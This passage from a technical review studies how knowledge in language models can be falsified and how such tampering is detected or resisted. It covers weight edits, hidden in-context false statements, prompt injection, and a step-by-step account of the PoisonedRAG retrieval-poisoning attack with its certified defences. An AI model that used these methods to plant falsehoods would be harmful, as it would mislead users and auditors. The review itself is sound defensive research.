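which is the share of the key's length that lies in the space of edited keys. The $N$ names with the highest scores are the suspects.

Sun and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The method found the right subject of every ROME edit, although they tried only five edits per combination of model and dataset. For MEMIT and AlphaEdit batches of 10 to 100 facts, it found between 93% and 100% of the subjects on average. The AlphaEdit result is more useful to a defender because EditScope almost always fails on that editor. The weight difference still shows which subjects AlphaEdit changed, even though AlphaEdit hides the planted object well.

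The candidate list has to include the right name, but it can be very long. The main tests used up to 2,000 subjects. When Sun and colleagues extended the list to ten million names from the film database IMDb, the share of subjects found fell by no more than 3%. An auditor could therefore check almost every person or place an attacker might lie about.

To find the relation, the method fills the subject's name into 1,000 candidate phrasings and measures how uncertain the old and new models are about the next token. An edit makes the new model much more certain when the phrasing matches the planted fact, so the method ranks phrasings by their relative drop in uncertainty, largest first. For MEMIT batches on CounterFact, the right phrasing came first in 35% to 57% of cases and was in the top 20 in 94% to 99%. For the band Anaal Nathrakh, the correct phrasing, "was created in", came only 17th,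 behind other phrasings about places. Results were worse on zsRE, where the right phrasing came first in at most 40% of cases. An auditor can try the top 20 phrasings on both models and look for answers that differ.

This also helps an operator who keeps a log of edits. If the log lists one correction about Germany but the difference has rank two, someone has made a second edit, and the scores point to its subject. Sun and colleagues suggest that regulators could verify updates this way.

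The experiments compare models that differ only by knowledge edits. Fine-tuning would complicate the calculation, because it can raise the rank of $\Delta W$ far above the number of edits. The edited key might still stand out if the edit is much stronger than the fine-tuning, but Sun and colleagues did not test this. They showed that whoever makes an edit can disguise such traces, so finding no suspicious subject doesn't prove that a model is unedited.

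## Can a false statement hidden in the prompt be detected and cancelled?

An app that passes questions on to a model can add a false statement that the user never sees. The model's weights don't change, so inspecting them won't reveal the statement.

Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, explain why such an intermediary might tamper with the question instead of the reply. Companies often sign a model's replies so that recipients can verify their source, but questions are usually sent unsigned. If the intermediary alters the question, the model writes the false answer in its own style, and the signature on that answer is genuine.

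### What the hidden text looks like

An IKE prompt contains 32 demonstrations, followed by the new fact and then the question. One such prompt falsely states that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English. An "update" demonstration gives the new fact that Jonathan Littell's mother tongue is Greek, followed by the phrase "Jonathan Littell, speaker of Greek". A "retain" demonstration gives a new fact about Rainer Maria Rilke, followed by a sentence about Moritz Cantor, who still speaks German.

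The user sees only the reply, but anyone who saw this prompt would notice that something was wrong. Many of the demonstrations are false too, and the prompt is very long. In one set of tests, IKE increased the average input from 8 tokens to 877.

### Ten probabilities

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, tested whether a user could detect the hidden text from the model's output alone. Some commercial services have returned the ten highest probabilities for the next token, so the researchers used only those. They took 2,000 false facts from CounterFact and recorded the probabilities for each question with and without the IKE text. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on half of the records and tested it on the other half. The last column of the table follows from the precision and recall (all figures in per cent):

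| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unedited prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 88.3 | 84.7 | 86.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-J | 82.7 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.2 | 86.1 | 83.0 | 21.3 |

If an intermediary tampered with one question in 100, only about 4% of the alarms on Llama 3.1 would be real.

The classifier needs examples of the attack on the same model. These examples are easier to get than examples of weight edits, because anyone who can query the model directly can write IKE prompts for it. Someone who can reach the model only through the suspicious app can't collect clean examples, because they don't know what the app adds to their prompts.

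A bigger problem is that the "unedited" prompts in this experiment contained only the question. The classifier may therefore have learned to detect long text before the question, whether or not that text was false. Legitimate services often add text to prompts, but Youssef and colleagues didn't test the classifier on harmless instructions or true facts.

Fastowski and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters. They selected questions that a model answered correctly and altered them in three ways. They put a relevant false sentence before the question, such as one giving Barbara McClintock's Nobel Prize to Marie Curie, or an unrelated sentence, or they added an instruction to answer wrongly. The table shows how often five of their seven models still answered questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, correctly (in per cent):

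| Model | Relevant false sentence | Unrelated sentence | Instruction to answer wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 94.0 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.5 | 91.1 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7 | 74.6 | 51.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 30.8 | 76.4 | 56.8 |

GPT-4o lost about as much accuracy from an unrelated sentence as from a relevant false one, so much of its small loss may not come from relying on the false statement. The instruction reduced both OpenAI models' accuracy far more, but it doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong answer the model gives.

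They then trained classifiers on how uncertain each model was about the tokens in its answer, again using the ten highest probabilities. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen altered question higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one. The average was 86.7% for relevant false sentences and 89% for unrelated ones. Unrelated sentences were at least as easy to detect as relevant lies, which is consistent with the classifiers responding to added text rather than to its falsity. A general classifier for all three kinds of tampering did worse than the specialised ones.

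The two studies also differ on what to look for. Youssef and colleagues expected an in-context edit to make the model more certain, as weight edits do. Fastowski and colleagues found that tampering mostly made models less certain, although relevant false sentences had mixed effects. These sentences lowered the uncertainty of Phi-3.5-mini on all three question sets and raised that of Llama-2-13B on all three, even though both models got more than 60% of the altered questions wrong. A fixed rule such as "distrust confident answers" would therefore fail on some models. An attacker could also try different wordings until the uncertainty looked normal, but neither study tested this.

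### Tokens that cancel what came before

In GPT-J, more than 60% of the original answers were still among the ten most probable tokens after an IKE edit, so Youssef and colleagues looked for a way to recover them. They add a "reversal token" between the hidden text and the question, and train it to make the model ignore everything before it.

The continuous version of this token is a new vector that corresponds to no word. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the vector, to minimise

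$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}[P_r \,\|\, P_o] + \mathrm{KL}[P_n \,\|\, P_o],$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

- $P_o$ is the model's next-token distribution for the question alone.
- $P_r$ is its distribution for the hidden text, the reversal token and the question, in that order.
- $P_n$ is its distribution for the reversal token and the question, without any hidden text.

The first term cancels the edit. The second keeps the token from changing answers when there is no edit.

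A continuous token works only if someone adds its vector to the model. Youssef and colleagues therefore also searched for discrete tokens, which are already in the model's vocabulary:

1. Start from an existing token, train it as above with a penalty for moving far, and note which of its coordinates change most.
2. Train a second vector that may change freely in those coordinates but has to stay close to real tokens in the others.
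3. Take the ten real tokens nearest to the result and keep the one that works best on a separate set of prompts.

They tried one to ten tokens of each type, with five training runs for each number. A reversal counts as successful if the model's next token is the same as without the edit. These are the averages, in per cent:

| Model | Original answer given, no reversal | With continuous tokens | With discrete tokens | Unedited prompts unchanged, continuous | Unedited prompts unchanged, discrete |
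|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.9 | 66.7 | 38.3 | 84.3 | 74.6 |
| GPT-J | 2.2 | 80.8 | 42.9 | 86.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 | 83.7 | 0.6 | 91.5 | 75.7 |

Continuous tokens recovered more than 80% of the original answers on the two larger models, but on GPT2-XL only the best runs reached that level.

The discrete averages for the GPT models combine two very different outcomes. When the search found the marker that signals the beginning of a text, that single token restored 76% of GPT2-XL's answers and 61% of GPT-J's. When the search found an ordinary word such as "Henry", that word restored about 4%. Developers often put this marker at the start of training texts, so a GPT model may have learned to treat what follows as a new document. In GPT2-XL, the IKE text reduced the model's attention to the question to 15% of its normal level, and adding the marker raised it to 38%. The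 marker didn't help on Llama 3.1, possibly because Meta trained that model differently.

Continuous tokens still change between 9% and 16% of answers to unedited prompts. Youssef and colleagues suggest running the detector first and adding the tokens only when it raises an alarm. On Llama 3.1, this would reverse about 72% of the edits and change about 2% of the answers to unedited prompts, if the detector's errors and the tokens' errors are unrelated. These figures again rest on the assumption that an unedited prompt contains only the question.

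They also tried continuous tokens on MQuAKE, a set of questions that require several reasoning steps, with prompts that stated the new facts without IKE's demonstrations. The tokens restored 96% of GPT2-XL's original answers and practically all of GPT-J's, but only 64% of Llama 3.1's. The GPT-J score may be misleading because the test compares only the first token of each answer, and a model may begin many different answers the same way.

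Mao and colleagues later tested such reversal methods and found that recovery was partial and unstable, though better on larger models. They contrast this with weight edits, which they describe as difficult to revert without the original model. That seems too pessimistic, since removing the largest components of the edited matrix reversed 80% of ROME edits on Llama 3 without the original weights. In-context edits are easier to undo in one important respect, because anyone who has the full prompt can delete them.

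### Who can add the token?

Deletion also weakens the case for giving reversal tokens to the model's operator. The token has to go between the false statement and the question, so the operator needs to know where the added text ends. An operator who knows that can delete the text and get the original answer every time, instead of about 84% of the time with the token.

The tokens would be more useful to someone who can add text but can't remove any, such as the user of a dishonest app. If the app puts its hidden text before the user's question and the user begins the question with a reversal token, the token comes after the hidden text, where it needs to be. But users can't type a continuous token unless the model's provider installs it and offers a way to use it. They may not be able to send the beginning-of-text marker either, because a service can treat it as ordinary characters. The app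 could also delete the token or put the false statement after it. Youssef and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs access to the model's weights, which users may find hard to get.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in outside material that the model reads, such as a web page. Its defence divides the work more clearly between the model's provider and app developers. The provider trains five special tokens and releases them with the model, and each app's developer decides whether to put them before the input. On the largest of five benchmarks, the tokens reduced the average success rate of hand-written attacks to 0.24%, compared with more than 11% for other defences that developers can add themselves. Against attacks that a program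 had optimised for the target model, the tokens reduced the success rate from 95.2% to 48.8%.

This division of labour works because the developer and the user are both honest and the attacker can't tamper with the tokens. But with a hidden knowledge edit, the app's developer may be the attacker. The training also teaches the model to ignore planted instructions, not false statements. A sentence that names the wrong chancellor of Germany contains no instruction, so the training gives the model no clear reason to ignore it.

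### Shorter edits

Special tokens can also strengthen an edit. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2026) replaces IKE's demonstrations with trained tokens before and after the new fact. The training makes the model's output match what the full IKE prompt would produce, while keeping answers about neighbouring facts the same as without the edit. On Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the demonstrations shortened the average prompt from 959 tokens to 58.

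With persuasion tokens, an operator can no longer find the edit by looking for unusually long prompts, and a user who asks related questions will notice less damage than with IKE. Before any edit, Llama 3 preferred the original answer to the planted one in 89.4% of cases on questions about neighbouring facts. This fell to 84.4% with IKE but only to 88.6% with persuasion tokens. A plain false sentence with no demonstrations lowered it to 49.4% but still changed the edited answer every time, so an attacker who doesn't mind side effects needs neither IKE nor persuasion tokens.

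The detector based on ten probabilities might still work, because persuasion tokens imitate the output that IKE produces. Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer warn that shorter prompts could make injection easier, but they report no test of detection or reversal. Reversal could be harder, because they trained the tokens to keep working when other edits come between the planted fact and the question, which is also where a reversal token would go. With 100 such edits in between, Llama 3 still preferred the planted answer in every case in the best configuration.

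Persuasion tokens also give defenders a new clue, because they need their own vectors in the model. An app that can only send text can't use them unless the provider has installed them, and a provider who has done so can search incoming prompts for them. If an attacker adds them to a republished model, comparing its vocabulary with the original's reveals the extra entries.

### When the hidden statement is true

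Services often add text to a prompt because the model is out of date. If an app adds the fact that Friedrich Merz is now Germany's chancellor, a successful reversal makes the model name Olaf Scholz again. The training objective rewards this because its target is always the answer the model would have given without any context. It also does not reward the model for following harmless instructions that come before the token, such as a request to answer in German.

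Youssef and colleagues tested reversal only on false facts from CounterFact and on MQuAKE, so their results don't show how many useful updates the tokens would cancel. A service could compute the answer with and without the added text and tell the user when the two differ. In the chancellor example, the user would see both names but still need outside evidence to choose between them.

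## Does better selection of facts for the prompt keep false ones out?

Operators also add facts to prompts to keep a model up to date without changing its weights. They store the updates as text and choose which ones to include for each question, because a prompt can't hold thousands of facts and irrelevant ones can change answers that should stay the same. Methods based on IKE also have to choose the demonstrations that go with each new fact.

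### Why similarity search chooses badly

The usual method turns the question and every stored text into vectors and picks the texts whose vectors are closest to the question's. The texts it finds are on the same topic but may not contain the answer. One update in a test set used by *Knowledge Updating?* falsely makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. A question about his mother's name closely resembles that update because both are about him, but the update doesn't help answer it. The paper found that such questions often scored so high that no similarity threshold could separate them from questions the update did apply to.

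*Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes the same weakness and adds a classifier that removes irrelevant entries after the search.

Choosing demonstrations by similarity can also produce unhelpful ones. IKE includes 16 "retain" examples, which show the model similar facts that should not change. In one test, a false edit changed a place's location, but some of the retain examples were about languages, and the model kept its old answer.

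### DR-IKE learns from the model's answers

Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, trained a small network to choose retain examples by whether they help an edit succeed. Their method, DR-IKE, never changes the language model and needs only its answers, so it also works on models behind a commercial interface. Training goes as follows:

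1. A similarity search picks the "copy" and "update" examples, which state and rephrase the new fact. These stay fixed. The search also collects a pool of possible retain examples.
2. The retriever gives each candidate $i$ in the pool a score $z_i$. It consists of a small BERT text encoder, whose weights stay fixed, and one trainable layer on top.
3. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $\pi_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. In reinforcement learning, such a rule for choosing actions is called a policy.
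4. DR-IKE adds the retain examples to the prompt one at a time, most probable first, and asks the language model the question after each addition.
5. The reward $r_t$ after step $t$ is $+1$ if the model gives the new object and $-1$ if it gives anything else.
6. The retriever's trainable layer changes to reduce the loss
$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t r_t \log \pi_{a_t},$$
where $a_t$ is the example added at step $t$. Reducing this loss makes an example more probable after a reward of $+1$ and less probable after $-1$.

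DR-IKE also learns a probability threshold $\sigma$ and only adds examples that exceed it. The threshold starts at zero. If adding an example makes a successful edit fail, DR-IKE raises $\sigma$ to the highest probability among the remaining candidates, which excludes them all. After training, the retriever ranks the pool once, cuts the list at $\sigma$ and sends a single prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, DR-IKE kept an average of about three retain examples instead of IKE's 16, and each answer took 3.8 seconds instead of 6.5.

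Nafee and colleagues trained the retriever on 300 edits from CounterFact, the standard set of false facts, and tested it on 100 others. The table shows IKE's results before the arrow and DR-IKE's after it, in per cent:

| Model | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 → 89 | 67 → 81 | 76 → 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 → 89 | 69 → 77 | 78 → 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 → 91 | 52 → 83 | 57 → 46 |

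According to its abstract, DR-IKE improves edit success by up to 17.1%, a relative increase from 76% to 89%, and preserves accuracy on unrelated queries. But the last column shows a loss of 8 to 11 points on neighbouring facts, because the reward doesn't test them. A simpler rule, which ranked the retain examples and always kept the top half, scored 86% on edited prompts with Llama 3.1 and preserved 78% of the neighbouring facts.

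The gains are also much smaller outside CounterFact. With Llama 3.1, success on edited prompts rose from 30% to 33% on zsRE and from 39% to 42% on WikiDataCounterFact, a set of false facts about well-known subjects. The similarity search found less similar examples in these datasets, so the retriever had worse ones to choose from.

### Rewarding all three goals

The August 2026 paper *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which shares three authors with the DR-IKE paper, criticises DR-IKE for this loss of specificity. Its method, MO-IKE, scores each finished prompt on three questions:

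$$r = \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{\text{edit}} = o'] - \lambda_1 \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{\text{para}} \ne o'] - \lambda_2 \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{\text{retain}} \ne o_{\text{n}}]$$

- $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.
- $\hat{y}_{\text{edit}}$ and $\hat{y}_{\text{para}}$ are the model's answers to the edited question and a paraphrase of it. Both should be the new object $o'$.
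- $\hat{y}_{\text{retain}}$ is its answer about a neighbouring fact, which should still be the original answer $o_{\text{n}}$.
- The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ were both 1 in the main tests.

A prompt that achieves all three goals scores 1, but one that also changes the neighbouring fact scores 0. DR-IKE's reward is the same in both cases.

MO-IKE can select copy, update and retain examples in any order, and it can also stop selecting. It is trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method also used to train language models to reason. For each edit, it builds eight prompts, subtracts the group's average reward from each prompt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the selections behind above-average prompts more probable.

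These are the results on CounterFact, in per cent:

| Model | Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | IKE | 78.0 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| | DR-IKE | 85.0 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| | MO-IKE | 92.0 | 79.0 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | IKE | 58.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 |
| | DR-IKE | 74.7 | 88.3 | 42.3 |
| | MO-IKE | 80.1 | 90.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | IKE | 98.7 | 94.7 | 46.3 |
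| | DR-IKE | 99.3 | 96.0 | 30.0 |
| | MO-IKE | 98.3 | 94.3 | 53.0 |

The new reward accounts for only part of the improvement. With both penalties removed, MO-IKE still kept 50.0% of neighbours on Llama 3.2, so about 15 points of its 23-point lead over DR-IKE came from its other changes.

The size of DR-IKE's loss is also uncertain. Nafee and colleagues reported that it kept 61% of neighbouring facts on Llama 3.2 3B, far more than the 34.7% in the later paper. Their figure for DR-IKE on Llama 3.1 8B (66%) is almost the same as the later paper's figure for MO-IKE (67.3%), and on Qwen2.5-7B it is ten points higher than MO-IKE's. The papers used different test samples, which may account for some of the gap. In both papers, DR-IKE protects neighbouring facts on CounterFact less well than IKE, but it's less clear how much MO-IKE improves on the original DR-IKE.

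All of these methods did poorly on UniEdit, a collection of 311,000 edits from many subject areas. MO-IKE had the best balance, but it succeeded on only 51.3% of edited prompts and preserved the answers to 14.3% of neighbouring prompts.

### Deciding whether a stored fact applies

DR-IKE and MO-IKE start from a known edit and look for examples to support it. A system with a large store of facts first has to decide whether any of them is relevant to the question. *Knowledge Updating?* proposes a simple method for this, called selective contextual reasoning (SCR). A similarity search retrieves a few candidates, and the language model picks the one that best matches the question or replies that none is relevant. If it picks one, the system puts that fact in the prompt under the label "Updated Fact". Otherwise, the model answers from memory.

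SCR needs no training. After 839 false updates about well-known subjects, Llama 3.1 8B with SCR gave the new answer to 92% of the edited questions and 84% of the paraphrases, and kept 98% of its correct answers to other questions. GRACE, which stores edits as vectors inside the model, did slightly better on edited questions but gave the new answer to only 0.1% of the paraphrases. SCR answered only 35% of the questions that required reasoning from the new fact or used another name for its subject, though GRACE answered only 8%. SCR also depends on the model that makes the selection, and with the older Llama 2 7B it succeeded on only 52% of the edited questions.

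In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) present LightEdit, which retrieves five stored facts and uses a separate classifier to estimate the probability that each is relevant. LightEdit adds the facts that score at least 50% to the prompt. If no fact reaches 50%, the unedited model answers.

LightEdit then weakens the model's original answer. It compares the probability $p_{\text{new}}$ of the answer's first token when the prompt includes the stored fact with the probability $p_{\text{old}}$ when it doesn't:

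$$\text{score} = \log p_{\text{new}} - 0.2 \log p_{\text{old}}.$$

Jung and colleagues define $p_{\text{old}}$ only for the original answer, but subtracting that one number from every token's score would not change the tokens' order. The formula works if the system calculates $p_{\text{old}}$ separately for each possible token, as in contrastive decoding, the earlier method that inspired the formula. For example, if the stored fact raises the new answer's probability from 1% to 45% and lowers the old answer's from 80% to 50%, the old answer is still more probable, but the new one has the higher score, at 0.12 against −0.65.

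After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B on zsRE, LightEdit gave the new answer to 95% of edited questions and left 99.7% of its answers to unrelated questions unchanged. Without the relevance classifier, irrelevant facts in the prompt reduced the share of unchanged answers to 46%. Without the adjustment to the scores, LightEdit gave the new answer to 90% of edited questions. The classifier was right in every case on zsRE but in only 83% of cases on CounterFact.

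### A planted fact can be relevant

None of these four methods checks whether a stored fact is true. DR-IKE's reward measures whether the model's answer matches the new object, not whether that object is true, so repeating a planted falsehood gets the same $+1$ as repeating a true correction. If the model gives the true answer instead of the planted one, the reward is $-1$, and DR-IKE learns to choose different examples next time.

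MO-IKE rewards correct answers only when they are about neighbouring facts. One of its sample edits falsely says that Ivan Ivanov-Vano, a Soviet animator, spoke French instead of Russian. With IKE's prompt, the model still answers "Russian", which the paper records as a failure. With DR-IKE's prompt, it answers "French" but also starts to say that Vladimir Smirnov spoke French. Only MO-IKE's prompt changes the answer about Ivanov-Vano while leaving the one about Smirnov correct. An editor would prefer this result, but it prevents an auditor from detecting the falsehood by asking about similar people.

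An attacker could also use MO-IKE to write more effective false prompts. A retriever trained only on Llama 3.2 gave practically the same results on Mistral-7B as one trained on Mistral itself. An attacker could therefore train a retriever on a public model and use it to tamper with questions to a private one.

*Knowledge Updating?* says that its second step guarantees knowledge that is "both accurate and applicable". But that step only instructs the model to pick the fact that best matches the question, so it doesn't test accuracy. A false entry about DiCaprio being a Syrian citizen would be the best match for a question about his nationality.

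LightEdit favours the stored fact even more strongly. It prompts the model to apply the stored information "instead of the actual facts", then adjusts the scores, which makes the true answer less likely if the model had learned it. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this ability could help automate misinformation and say their method doesn't directly address misuse.

Selection offers some protection. A relevance check can reject a planted entry that the search returned for containing the right names but that doesn't help answer the question, and it limits a false entry's effect on unrelated questions. But an attacker who wants to change a particular answer will write an entry that addresses the question directly, and a more accurate relevance check will admit that entry more reliably.

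*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* shows that selecting documents by similarity does little to keep out false ones. Its stress test added 600 distractors to the store. For every question, the search returned the correct, the outdated and the misleading document and none of the distractors, so the language model still had to work out which of the three was true.

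Some methods do not decide what to store. *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026) trains a router to choose one stored edit or none for each question, but it fixes the contents of the store before the test begins.

### Adding trust to the score

A system could rank entries by how far it trusts them as well as by how relevant they are. A simple version gives entry $i$ the score

$$S_i = r_i + w\,t_i,$$

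where $r_i$ is its relevance, $t_i$ is its trust and $w$ sets how much trust counts.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. A user asks who the chancellor of Germany is. The store holds a true entry about Friedrich Merz, a planted one that names a losing candidate, and an unrelated fact about Germany.

| Stored entry | Relevance | Trust | Score with $w = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The chancellor of Germany is [losing candidate]" | 0.94 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
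| "The Bundestag elected Friedrich Merz chancellor on 6 May 2025" | 0.86 | 0.9 | 1.04 |
| "Berlin is the capital of Germany" | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

By relevance alone, the planted entry wins because its author copied the wording of the question. With the trust term, the true entry wins.

The weight has to be chosen with care. If $w$ is below about 0.11, the planted entry still ranks first. If it is above 1.6, the fact about Berlin ranks first because it is the most trusted of the three, even though it doesn't answer the question. Removing irrelevant entries first and using trust only to choose among the rest would be safer.

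Ranking also fails when the planted entry is the only relevant one, because there is nothing to rank above it. The system would need to ignore entries below a minimum trust score, such as 0.5, and let the model answer from memory. But if the only relevant entry were a true report from an unknown source that Merz is chancellor, the system would ignore that too, and an outdated model would still name Olaf Scholz.

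### Evidence for a trust score

The text of an entry can't establish its own trustworthiness, because the attacker wrote it. The evidence has to come from elsewhere:

- a reliable record of who added the entry and where the claim came from, which an attacker can't change by editing the text;
- the source's past accuracy on similar subjects;
- confirmation from sources that did not copy one another;
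- the date, because a parliamentary report from 2021 naming Olaf Scholz is as trustworthy as the 2025 report naming Merz, but no longer current.

If any of this evidence is easy to fake, the trust term can make the selection worse. In the example, a planted page that passed for an official parliamentary site would get the same trust of 0.9 as the true entry. It would then rank above the true entry for every value of $w$, because it is also more relevant.

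*MARK* (2025), a system that manages the memories of AI agents, gives each memory a trust score. It updates the score based on the previous score, how often the system has recalled the memory and how often someone has validated it as correct. A new memory starts with a default score, and the system eventually disregards the memory if its score never rises above that level.

That is a weaker safeguard than checking a memory before it is used, because a planted falsehood could influence answers until its trust score fell. A second score, for persistence, can also keep a memory whose trust is below the threshold. This protects useful memories that few people have checked or that users disagree about, but it could protect a disputed falsehood too. The trust score also depends on who validates the memories. If ordinary users can mark them as correct, an attacker with several accounts could raise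 the score of a false one.

*Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) keeps unverified claims available in an agent's memory without counting them as confirmed knowledge. In the chancellor example, such a system could keep a new report about Merz until someone confirmed it, instead of having to accept or discard it. It would still need a way to confirm the report, since relevance to the question doesn't show whether the report is true.

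## Can honest passages outvote planted ones?

A stored falsehood that answers the question directly will pass a relevance check. But a search usually returns several passages, and an outsider who can add to the document store may have written only one or two of them. Several defences therefore rely on agreement among the passages, which doesn't require identifying trustworthy authors.

### How PoisonedRAG works

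Most of these defences were built to stop PoisonedRAG, an attack from 2024. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, illustrate it with a question about which disease HIV causes. The true answer is AIDS, but the attacker wants the system to answer "syphilis". The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer.
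2. A language model writes a short passage that leads to the false answer.
3. The attacker puts the question itself at the start of the passage, so that a similarity search will rank it highly. An attacker who knows the search model's parameters can also optimise the wording.
4. The attacker adds the passage to the store. The standard version of the attack adds five passages for each question.

The attacker doesn't need access to the language model or to the user's question. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted only one passage per question. It reached the top five search results for 97% to 100% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini then gave the false answer to 69% of the questions taken from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

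### Counting the answers

A model normally processes all the passages together, so a planted one can change how it uses the others. RobustRAG, another system from 2024, has the model answer the question from each passage separately and then combines the answers. This way, a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

Suppose a search returns ten passages. Seven support the true answer, one supports a false answer, and two don't answer the question. If an attacker replaces two of the seven with passages that support the false answer, the true answer still wins by 5 votes to 3. Replacing three gives a tie at 4 votes each.

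In general, let $a$ be the number of votes for the true answer and $b$ the number for the most popular false one. In the worst case, each planted passage takes a vote from the true answer and adds one to the false answer. The true answer is then certain to survive $m$ planted passages if

$$a - m > b + m, \quad\text{or}\quad m < \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

With 7 votes against 1, $m$ has to be less than 3.

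An operator sees only the votes after any attack. If the count is 5 to 3 and two planted passages may have replaced honest ones, the original count could have been 7 to 1 for the same answer or 3 to 5 against it. To rule out a reversal by two planted passages, the operator needs a lead of more than four votes.

The guarantee also rests on some assumptions about the passages:

- The attacker controls no more than $m$ of them. The five that PoisonedRAG adds could fill half of a set of ten.
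- Each honest passage that counts towards the true answer contains enough information to answer the question alone.
- The search returns enough of these passages.
- The system recognises differently worded answers as the same answer.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) argues that real searches rarely return enough passages that each answer the question. Zhang and colleagues' data support this. They had GPT-4o-mini judge the top five results for 50 search queries, without any attack, and for most queries fewer than three passages supported the correct answer. If two passages support the correct answer and no other passage contradicts it, replacing one of the two with a planted passage produces a tie.

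RobustRAG's results also vary with the kind of question. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested it with Mistral-7B and one planted passage in ten. On MS-MARCO, a set of questions typed into the Bing search engine, RobustRAG reduced the attack's success rate from 34% to 3%. On HotpotQA, the rate fell only from 60% to 30%. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one passage. Few honest passages can therefore yield the right answer alone, which probably explains the weaker result. Without any attack, RobustRAG reduced accuracy on HotpotQA from 73% to 57%. On Natural Questions, it took about six times as long per question as an undefended system.

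### PRA-RAG limits how far the evidence can move

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid generating an answer for every passage. They compare groups of passages as vectors:

1. Retrieve eight passages and form all 56 possible groups of three.
2. Turn each passage into a vector and join the three vectors in each group end to end.
3. For each group, find the smallest angle within which more than half of all the groups lie.
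4. Select the group with the smallest such angle.
5. Average the vectors of its three passages, giving more weight to those most similar to the question, and pass the result to the language model.

The guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be free of planted passages. For $K$ passages, groups of size $n$ and $m$ planted passages, this means

$$\binom{K-m}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}.$$

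If one of the eight passages is planted, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. If two are planted, only 20 are clean, which is less than half, so the guarantee covers just one planted passage. Tan and colleagues say that 20% of the passages in their main tests are poisoned, but they round down, so those tests also have one poisoned passage in eight.

PRA-RAG certifies a limit on how far an attack can turn the selected vector, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will answer correctly. The limit is very loose. Against the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, it averaged 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) with Mistral-7B and 1.74 radians (about 100 degrees) with Vicuna-7B. Vectors at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so an attack could stay within the limit and still replace most of the meaning.

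Tan and colleagues say that the method doesn't need a strict separation between clean and poisoned passages. In their appendix, however, they assume a gap between the two groups and explain that without one, no method of this kind can guarantee a clean selection.

The measured results are much better than the guarantee. With Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 46% to 1%. Even with four planted passages out of 20, which is outside the certified range, the rate was at most 3%. Tan and colleagues report little loss of accuracy when there is no attack, which is true of Mistral-7B on Natural Questions (61% to 60%) but not of Vicuna-7B, which fell from 67% to 53%.

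Answers took about six seconds with eight passages and more than a minute with 16, because the number of groups grows quickly. Checking a random sample of 200 groups reduced the time for 16 passages to about 12 seconds.

### RAGSentinel removes the odd ones out

RAGSentinel measures how each passage changes the hidden state of a separate, smaller model, which reads the question alone and then with each passage. Quan and colleagues discard the dimensions that barely respond, shorten unusually large changes and subtract the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic. They then score each passage by its distance from the centre of the group and from its nearest neighbours. With ten passages, they send at most the five with the best scores to the language model.

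Their theorem gives a stronger guarantee than PRA-RAG's. If fewer than half of the passages are planted, the honest ones resemble one another, and the planted ones lie far enough from them, those five passages contain no planted text.

"Far enough" turns out to be very far. Let $h$ be the average change produced by the honest passages, $p$ the change produced by a single planted one, and $D$ the greatest distance between any two honest changes, all measured before subtracting the average. With one planted passage in ten, subtracting the average moves the honest centre to $(h-p)/10$. The theorem requires the length of this vector to exceed $1.25D$, so

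$$\|h-p\| > 12.5\,D.$$

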